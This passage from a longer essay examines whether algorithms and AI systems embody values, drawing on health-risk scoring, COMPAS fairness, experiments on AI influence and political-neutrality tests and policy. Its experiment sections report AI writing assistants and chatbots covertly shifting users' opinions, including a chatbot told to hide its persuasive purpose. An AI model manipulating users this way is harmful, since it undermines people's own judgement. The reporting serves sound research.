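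Spending alone might not have revealed a problem, because Black patients cost more on average than White patients, at $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But they also had more chronic illnesses, 1.9 on average compared with 1.2, so spending per illness was roughly $4,400 for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients. The money also paid for different kinds of care, with Black patients making almost twice as many emergency visits but fewer outpatient visits. As Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explains, patients who cost the same could therefore have very different needs.

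More accurate predictions of spending would not have solved this. The developers' mistake may not have been one of values. If they wanted to find the neediest patients and thought that spending tracked need equally well in both groups, they made a factual error that checking the facts would have corrected. But choosing a better target still requires judgements that no record can settle. Someone has to decide whether three mild illnesses amount to more need than one severe illness, and whether the places should go to the sickest patients or to those who would benefit most.

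Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the algorithm's maker to test a version that predicted flare-ups of chronic illness as well as costs. NIHCM, an American health-care research foundation, reports that considering health as well as spending can greatly reduce the bias. In 2020 Milliman, which sells risk models, tested two models that rely on diagnoses and found no sign of racial bias by the same definition. This is encouraging, though Milliman was testing its own products.

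The maker of the original algorithm responded to the study by saying that its products were no substitute for a doctor's expertise. An instrumentalist could give the same response, since it makes the user responsible. Shantanu Phatakwala, writing for the health-care company Evolent, thinks it is unrealistic to expect doctors to make up for a model's flaws. The hospital's rules support this objection, since patients with the lowest scores weren't referred to a doctor.

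Even a well-chosen target needs checking over time. OncoDaily (2025) published a researcher's summary of a study of an algorithm that identifies high-risk American veterans. Between 2018 and 2020, the share of false alarms among those it flagged rose from about 82% to about 86%, partly because the outcome it predicted had become rarer. Flagging veterans may still be worthwhile with that many false alarms. At 82%, it is worthwhile on average if a missed case is more than 4.6 times as harmful as a false alarm. At 86%, a missed case has to be more than 6.1 times as harmful, so the same policy needs a stronger justification.

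### Two groups and three kinds of fairness

Even if developers choose a good target and the predictor works equally well for both groups, they may still have to choose between different kinds of fairness. This conflict became famous because of COMPAS, a program that many American judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Johnson describes how the news organisation ProPublica analysed more than 7,000 uses of it in 2016 and found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants. But later analysis showed that defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate, whatever their race.

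Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues both proved that these findings are compatible. We might want a predictor to give scores that correspond to the same risk in each group, to raise false alarms at the same rate among people who are not at risk, and to miss the same share of those who are. When the groups have different base rates, meaning the predicted outcome is more common in one than in the other, no imperfect predictor can do all three.

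For example, in two groups of patients, 60% of those the predictor flags return to hospital (its precision is 0.6), and it misses 40% of the patients who return. The base rate of return is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who return | 500 | 300 |
| Returning patients flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Returning patients missed | 200 | 120 |
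| Patients who don't return | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In general, with base rate *b*, precision *v* and miss rate *m*, the false-positive rate is

*b*/(1−*b*) × (1−*v*)/*v* × (1−*m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the false-positive rates must differ too. The developers could lower group A's rate to 17% without missing more patients if they found a way to flag only 86 of its healthy patients. But then a flag would mean different things in the two groups, because 78% of flagged patients in group A would return, compared with 60% in group B.

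A perfect predictor would avoid the conflict because it would make no errors to distribute. Nobody can build one for hospital visits or crimes, so developers have to decide which kind of equality matters most. That depends on what happens to the people who are flagged. In court, a false alarm may keep someone in jail. At the hospital, it gives someone a nurse they didn't need, and the patients who suffer are those the predictor misses.

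Johnson says that both sides of the COMPAS debate argue about risks, as Rudner would expect. Critics say that wrongly flagging Black defendants is especially harmful because the justice system already treats Black Americans worse. Defenders say that judges might be more biased without the program. Johnson adds that the theorem applies to human judges as much as to software. This helps the instrumentalist's case, because the conflict then comes from the different base rates and from what people want, and would remain if the hospital or the court stopped using the software.

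The base rates may not describe the people accurately either. Johnson discusses a proposal by James Johndrow and Kristian Lum to make predictions of reoffending independent of race, partly because the data record rearrests, not crimes, and the police don't arrest everyone equally often. Johndrow and Lum leave it to policymakers and ethicists to judge whether this is the right standard. It would be a bad standard for the hospital in Obermeyer and colleagues' study, where the Black patients really were sicker, because giving both groups the same spread of scores would keep help from patients who needed it.

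### What calibration leaves open

Many of these choices disappear if a predictor only reports calibrated probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients it gives a 20% chance of returning do return. A predictor that only reports these probabilities needs no threshold and no extra weight on either outcome. LawZero wants the part of its Scientist AI that estimates probabilities to be neutral in this way.

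But calibration doesn't determine what probability the predictor should assign to a given patient. If 20% of all patients return, a predictor that assigns everyone 20% is calibrated. So is one that assigns 5% to half the patients and 35% to the other half, if each half returns at that rate. The second is more informative and scores higher on log likelihood, but the hospital may need to know more about its patients to build it, and somebody has to decide whether to ask them about their income or housing.

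The conflict over fairness also remains. Suppose a predictor knows only each patient's group, and gives everyone in group A a 50% chance of illness and everyone in group B a 30% chance. If those are the groups' actual rates, the predictor is perfectly calibrated for both. But a patient in group A who will stay well gets a higher score than one in group B who will also stay well. Kleinberg and colleagues' proof covers average scores like these, so it applies even if nobody sets a threshold.

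An instrumentalist can accept almost all of this. Sterkenburg takes the question of whether an algorithm is value-laden to be about its engineers' design choices, and Pitt never denied that engineers have values. Sterkenburg also draws on the philosopher Zina Ward, who thinks it trivial that values help cause scientists' choices, since every project begins with somebody's decision to pursue it. Pitt made a similar complaint about finding values in artefacts. Ward is more interested in cases where a value gives someone a reason for a choice, as caution does for the doubled weight.

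But some of these choices are easier to separate from the software than others. The hospital can change a threshold, and it can undo a weight if the developers disclose it. To predict need instead of spending, however, it would have to go back to the patients' records and train a new model. Design theorists can say that being this hard to separate is what it means for a value to belong to an artefact. An instrumentalist will say that the hospital has bought the wrong instrument. Neither can defend the score as only maths, because people chose what it predicts.

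LawZero doesn't think people should try to be as neutral as its predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the interests that shape human science are "not a defect but a condition of responsibility". They say they want a disinterested machine because they aren't yet sure AI can handle that responsibility. Their plan leaves the value judgements to the people who use the answers. The makers of COMPAS intended a similar division of labour, with the score as the first of five steps and practitioners responsible for the rest. Yet Johnson cites studies in which risk scores swayed judges' rulings, often increasing sentencing disparities.

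## What experiments show about effects on users

Design and mediation theorists expect some systems to influence their users in ways nobody asked for, as when a doctor listens less carefully after seeing a low score. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different versions of a system, or to no system, and comparing what they later think or do. This is much like the affordance theorist's comparison of people with and without an artefact.

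Many of the results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 58th percentile.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, as some email programs do. The assistant used GPT-3, with hidden instructions to suggest text arguing that social media is good to one group and text arguing that it is bad to the other. Participants with the assistant could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

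People who wrote about social media with an AI assistant that took a side were about twice as likely to argue that side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. The survey took place in the same session, so the experiment does not show how long the change lasted.

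Convenience explains part of the effect on the writing, since people who finished quickly followed the assistant more. But people who took four to six minutes also followed it, and on average people wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Few writers noticed the slant, as only 10% thought the suggestions were unbalanced when the suggestions matched their opinion, and 30% when they didn't.

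These people wanted to write a post, and the software also changed their opinions. Because the control group had no assistant, comparing it with the others mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of having any assistant. Comparing the two assisted groups avoids this problem, since their software differed only in the hidden instruction. They ended up about 0.4 standard deviations apart. An instrumentalist can answer that the slant came from people with an aim, because the researchers wrote the instruction and deliberately made it strong.

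Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues ran two further experiments, in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about several public issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that the writers' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and moved further than when people read similar suggestions as static text. Some of the influence therefore seems to come from putting the suggestions inside the sentence a person is writing, and not only from the arguments they contain.

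*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias and that telling them about it before or after the task did not reduce its effect. Mor Naaman, who worked on this study and the one from 2023, told Scientific American that "nothing helped".

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests why. The writers it describes accepted only ideas they agreed with, so they may have felt in control, but an opinionated assistant had already filtered the ideas they could choose from. A warning to reject bad arguments doesn't restore the ideas the assistant left out. By the paper's own account, its evidence is not strictly causal and applies mainly to assistants with a slant.

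An AI assistant can change how its users come across even if nobody has given it a slant. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,939 people write paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI help. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which ones had been written with AI. With AI help, the writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. When the researchers trained models to reduce the distortions that writers disliked, writers accepted the models' text less often.

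This is better evidence for the design side than a slanted assistant is, because the writers wanted to state their own opinions and the help worked against that. But they chose the distorted text knowingly, so an instrumentalist could say that they valued sounding good more than being understood correctly, and got what they wanted.

### Feeds in a different order

Unlike a writing assistant, a feed recommender doesn't write anything. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether the order of posts alone affects users. They studied 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model that looked for posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and inserted more of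 them for others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

People who saw fewer of the hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-term trend in American partisan animosity. Participants took the final survey the day after the experiment, so it is unclear whether the change lasted. People had felt angrier and sadder while scrolling through the more hostile feed, but the final survey showed no such difference. About three quarters of all participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience.

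A longer trial found smaller effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. One alternative replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for opponents and support for political violence did not change detectably. The final survey took place while the altered feeds were still running, so this trial also provides little evidence about which effects remain after a feed returns to normal.

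Both experiments fit the affordance and mediation accounts, since people kept using social media for their own reasons but came to feel differently about their opponents. But researchers designed these rankings to have political effects, so learning what ordinary rankings do requires testing the rankings that platforms actually use.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected with the posts users would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm's selections expressed more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17. These were reactions to particular posts, however, and may not last. Researchers working with Meta changed people's Facebook feeds during the 2020 election and found no effect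 on polarization. One of those experiments, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such null results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one ended up 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed. For instance, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change.

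Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the other 3,759 people. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. An artefact's effects can therefore outlast its use, so a null result from switching a feed off may mean either that the feed has no influence or that its earlier influence has persisted.

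This experiment supports the design side more than the other feed experiments do, because it tested a real product in ordinary use. It doesn't show that anybody at X wanted the political effect. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company, already favoured right-wing posts.

### Chatbots with and without orders to persuade

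The largest effects come from chatbots that people have told to change users' minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Every model in the treatment groups was instructed to persuade. People who talked to a model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved 8.34 points further towards its side, on a 100-point scale, than people who had no persuasive conversation. When the model was also told to use facts and evidence, the difference was 10.60 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models tested, people retained between 36% and 42% of the initial shift.

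This result appears to support the instrumentalist, since the models persuaded people when instructed to, and better instructions made them more persuasive. But the experiments had no group in which the same models discussed the same issues without trying to persuade anyone, so they can't show that the instruction was necessary. They also provide some evidence about the effect of design. When two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were given the same task, the newer one shifted people's views about 3.5 points more.

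Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders, and again instructed both to persuade. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the issues and could earn cash bonuses. The researchers then made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, cutting its replies from about 294 words to 55 and delaying them by an average of 92 seconds. This reduced its lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching from 4.1 points to zero. The instruction to persuade had not changed, so the length and pace of the replies accounted for the lead.

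Most of the effect wore off. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

It also matters whether people know what the AI system has been told to do. Since August 2026, European Union law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to the same persuasive chatbot. It moved people 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, a difference too small to matter. Nearly everyone had realised it was a chatbot anyway. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose,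 and moved only 6.3 points.

This disclosure halved the chatbot's effect, while warnings did not reduce the effect of a slanted writing assistant. One possible reason is that a chatbot's arguments are visible, so people can argue back once they know its purpose. Participants in the third group said they did this more. It may be harder to treat a suggestion that completes one's own sentence as an opponent's argument. If so, both the deployer's purpose and the form of the system matter. However, the two studies used different topics, models and warnings, and nobody has compared the two kinds of system directly.

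Language models can shift users' political opinions even when nobody has asked them to persuade. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which popular chatbots' summaries, given in response to simple questions about history, shifted people's social and political opinions. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that this happened even when the summaries were factually accurate. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) reports similar influence on American voters who discussed the presidential candidates with language models. The models leaned to the left, but the researchers hadn't designed them to persuade, and the paper describes the influence as unintentional. In Aldahoul and Ibrahim (2025), *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved 3.5 percentage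 points towards the position the researchers had measured in that model.

In a University of Washington experiment, some chatbots were told to take a side but were not told to persuade anyone, and they still influenced users' opinions. According to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*, the researchers recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. The participants used a chatbot to learn about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, on which few people have firm views. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* explains that hidden instructions told some of the chatbots to answer as a partisan, for example as a radical left Democrat.

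So the effect appears even when no deployer has ordered persuasion. An effect that appeared only under such orders would have best supported the instrumentalist's view. The effect may well be larger when there is an order, but the studies differ too much in topics, models and scales to say by how much.

### Taking a machine's advice

Some systems influence people just by giving an answer. In one experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or happy, then saw a biased classifier's answer. They changed their minds on 32.7% of the trials in which the classifier disagreed with them, and on 0.3% of the trials in which it agreed. Although the classifier had no goal and made no argument, people became more biased after working with it.

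*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could consult AI advice that was usually wrong. People who had access to the advice almost stopped saying that they didn't know. When people weren't paid for correct answers, those with the advice answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers for wrong ones. When the researchers paid for accuracy, people asked for advice less often and did better.

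Both sides can use this result. The same advice did less harm when people had a reason to be accurate, as an instrumentalist would expect. But even people paid for accuracy said "I don't know" much less often than people without the AI, so wanting to be accurate did not fully protect them.

In other experiments, advice has had no effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another person, and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed the donations.

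Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found the opposite when they told an AI to raise money for Save the Children. People who talked to it gave away 21.3 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, and 14.7 points more than people who talked to professional fundraisers. When people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between those who had talked to the AI and those who had talked to the fundraisers. The contrast with the lottery fits the instrumentalist view, since the AI told to raise money raised it and the adviser did not. But £1 is much easier to give away than £97, and people in the lottery who got advice had stated a preference before the conversation began.

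### Influence is not yet embodiment

All these experiments measure influence, and an instrumentalist who holds Peterson and Spahn's weak thesis can accept all the results. The inference from "this feed makes people more conservative" to "this feed embodies a conservative value" requires a further premise about what it takes to embody a value, and the accounts differ on what it takes.

The shift of 0.12 standard deviations measured on X is not enough to establish whether the feed embodies a political value. Kroes and van de Poel could say that it does if someone designed the feed to favour conservative views. If the tilt is a by-product of chasing engagement, the feed resembles van de Poel's recommender, which spreads untruth although nobody wanted it to. The shift would be the same in both cases. An affordance theorist can ignore the designers' intentions but must say whether there is reason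 to welcome or oppose the shift. Conservatives and liberals will disagree about that, and surveying users cannot resolve their disagreement.

A null result doesn't settle the question either. On van de Poel's account, an adviser designed to be honest could still embody honesty even if nobody followed its advice, just as the speed bump on a racing circuit still embodies the value it was designed for.

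Random assignment also has a limit as a way to study conversations. It identifies the effect of being assigned to a kind of chatbot, but *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that what the chatbot then writes depends partly on the user. For example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll will have very different conversations with the same rude chatbot. This fits mediation theory, which attributes the effect to the user and the software together.

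Experiments can test a claim that many instrumentalists find natural, that a tool's effects depend on what people want from it, by keeping everyone's aims the same and changing one feature of the system. Some studies come close. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots gave people the same facts, but two framed them in terms of either pacifism or saving public money. The framing alone changed how people divided a budget, compared with a neutral chatbot, though the study was small and exploratory. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a similar design. Everyone makes eight decisions with an AI adviser, and the only difference is whether the AI sometimes declines to advise on the first six. The researchers then measure how readily people accept its advice on the last two.

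A better test would also vary the deployer's instructions. Suppose everyone is paid the same amount to write a post stating their own opinion. The researchers tell the assistant either to help or to persuade the writer, and they show its suggestions either inside the text or in a separate box. The invented figures below show how many points people might move towards the side the model already favours.

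| | Ordered to help | Ordered to persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions inside the text | 5 | 11 |
| Suggestions in a separate box | 1 | 7 |

Here the instruction to persuade adds 6 points wherever the suggestions appear, and putting the suggestions inside the text adds 4 points with or without that instruction. If the first column had contained only zeros, the influence would have depended entirely on someone's wish to persuade. A second survey a month later would show whether either effect lasts.

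The hospital could run a simple version of this. All its doctors would use the same score and try to find the patients in the middle band who most need extra care. A random half of the doctors would see the score before examining a patient, and the rest would see it afterwards. If the first group turned away seriously ill patients more often, the timing of the score would be the cause, since both groups had the same aim. An instrumentalist could still hold the person who chose the timing responsible, but that person may have wanted the sickest patients to get help as much as the doctors did.

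## Attempts to build systems that answer neutrally

Developers who want a neutral question-answering system have to work to make it neutral. If such systems were neutral by default, developers would only have to avoid adding a slant. Anthropic gives its language model Claude written instructions to be balanced and, in training, rewards it for answers that don't reveal whether it is liberal or conservative (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). A company also has to decide what counts as a neutral answer before it can train a model to give one.

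### One question, four kinds of neutrality

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a hospital should take race into account when deciding who gets extra care. The chatbot could decline to answer. It could give each view equal space, or give each view space in proportion to how many people hold it. Or it could argue for whichever side the user asks for, as long as it would argue the other side equally well for someone who asked.

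If 30% of the public and 60% of health-policy experts thought the hospital should consider race, a ten-sentence answer would divide up as follows.

| Idea of neutrality | Sentences for | Sentences against |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | 0 | 0 |
| Equal space | 5 | 5 |
| Mirror the public | 3 | 7 |
| Mirror the experts | 6 | 4 |
| Treat mirrored requests alike: user wants the case for | 10 | 0 |
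| Treat mirrored requests alike: user wants the case against | 0 | 10 |

Declining to answer and giving both sides equal space also treat the two users alike, but only because neither gets the essay they asked for. If the system mirrors public opinion, the user on the less popular side gets a less thorough case than the other user.

Each approach also requires a decision that neutrality can't settle. Some people think the hospital should ignore race but predict illness instead of spending. If the chatbot treats that as a third side and gives each side a third of the answer, opponents of using race get two thirds of the space. If a chatbot mirrors opinion, someone must choose whose opinion it mirrors. One that treats mirrored requests alike may have to exaggerate the weaker case or leave out some evidence for the stronger one. If the chatbot declines to answer, the hospital will probably carry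 on as before, which favors people who prefer the present rules.

### Is full neutrality possible?

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that taking no position favours the stronger side, and that there is no neutral point between left and right because moderate views are political too. They add that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, and that nobody could confirm a system had achieved it, since the system's effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions can't be fully known. They also identify technical obstacles. People with political leanings write the training data and rate the answers, and a language model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer because its output is partly random.

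Some of these arguments prove less than they seem to. The lack of a neutral midpoint is a problem for a chatbot that offers moderate opinions, but not for one that only describes what each side thinks. The argument about the stronger side holds only if neutrality is judged by its effects. A referee who applies the same rules to both teams is neutral in another sense, even if the better team usually wins.

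Fisher and colleagues acknowledge a similar reply from political philosophy, that neutrality only requires people not to justify political principles by claiming that one way of life is superior. They accept that this kind of neutrality may be possible for people who admit that it rests on values like tolerance. But a chatbot that was neutral in this way would still promote tolerance, so it could be neutral between political views without being free of values.

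"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It" concludes that neutrality comes in degrees and proposes eight ways to approximate it. For example, a system could label its slanted answers as slanted, or its makers could publish a "political nutrition label" describing its leanings. Another proposal, uniform neutrality, gives everyone the same answer to the same question, whatever the system knows about them. Its opposite, reflective neutrality, matches each user's own leaning, much as a therapist repeats a patient's thought back to them.

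In a small test of several models, the researchers also asked questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they thought the models should answer directly. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Whether these indirect answers are a fault depends on whether human rights are politically disputed, and the researchers describe their choice of desired answers as subjective. On factual questions, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, which is the problem of inductive risk again.

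### What the measurements find

Many researchers have measured slant by giving language models questionnaires designed for people, such as the Political Compass test. But OpenAI argues in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that multiple-choice questions cover only a narrow range of what people ask chatbots. The format can also change the result. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended tests of how models handle conflicts between values. In the open-ended tests, the models gave less support to protective values such as harmlessness and more to personal values such as user autonomy.

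Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterm elections. The models were told to name one candidate without hedging. Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. Neither model's answers followed local opinion. For example, GPT named the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. OpenAI replied that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

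The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives that reply some support. A Princeton team had 160 people in five states ask their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, mostly through what they emphasised. This small shift is a bias by the standard of uniform neutrality but a modest success by the standard of reflective neutrality. The figures are preliminary.

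Other researchers compare models with the political parties of a particular country. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study in which six models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues. Most models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. This is good evidence that the other five don't serve any one Swedish party. It doesn't show that they are neutral, because the middle is itself a political position and varies by country.

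Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors asked users whether models' answers seemed politically slanted. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral, and more users trusted them. Companies care about how neutral their models seem to users, but an answer can seem neutral to most people because it repeats what they already believe.

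### Developers' tests of their own models

Anthropic tests for the fourth kind of neutrality, equal treatment of mirrored requests. In November 2025 it published results from 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, each pair written from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models tested, graded whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

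The same test shows that the definitions also conflict in practice. Opus 4.1 treated the two sides alike in 95% of cases but acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its answers, so it would score much lower under a definition that requires a neutral answer to present both sides. Grok 4 did well at writing for both sides, while a later version, Grok 4.7, nearly always named the Republican when forced to choose. These results are compatible, because a model can write well for both parties and still choose the same one every time.

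The graders had to interpret even-handedness too. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the cases they both graded, more than the 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it.

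OpenAI's political bias test, from October 2025, has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the example answers that OpenAI prepared to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. The journalist Benj Edwards complains that OpenAI never defines bias and is instead trying to stop certain behaviours (Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*). That describes the test fairly, though engineers can at least work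 on a list of behaviours.

Scores have risen since. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from a machine-run site, cites an October 2026 Anthropic post in which three newer Claude models scored 99% for even-handedness. So developers can come close to neutrality once they have specified what it means.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

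*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritise accuracy and objectivity and to acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. A vendor can comply by disclosing, for example, the model's standing instructions or its test results.

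The order gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. The only ideology the order names is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. The first principle would require a federal chatbot asked about the hospital's score to report that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Some people consider "systemic racism" the accurate name for the cause, and others consider the phrase ideological, so the chatbot would look partisan to somebody whether or not it used the phrase.

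The Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance to agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in December 2025. It repeats the neutrality principle but drops the mention of DEI. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, and may ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. The guidance lapses after two years unless the office's director extends it. Agencies may apply it to other kinds of AI, but it discusses only generative ones, such as image and voice tools. It would not normally cover a risk score, though a risk score could affect far more people's care than a chatbot's choice of words.

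Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for asking agencies to revise existing contracts only where practicable (Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*). The center and others had warned that Grok breached the order, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok.

Officials then tried to write the demand for neutrality into contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, first proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts" to ensure that models met the principles. The June 2026 draft was stricter and required contractors to ensure that models met them, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. A contractors' coalition answered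 that its members could not in general "guarantee model neutrality" in systems they didn't control, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

The final clause took effect in October 2026. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend its use at any time. The wording may change again because formal rulemaking is still to come.

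### Whose slant is it?

Politicians and companies may also have reasons to talk about neutrality that have little to do with what a model says. Koenig and Rone (2026), in *From tech wars to tech culture wars?*, distinguish values shaping, in which governments and businesses deliberately influence the values in AI systems, from values signalling, in which they try to use people's perception of values in those systems. The executive order arguably does both, since it sets terms for vendors and has "woke AI" in its title. Anthropic's test may also do both. Fortune (2025) noted that the company was highlighting its neutrality just as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Koenig and Rone add that values often get into AI systems unintentionally.

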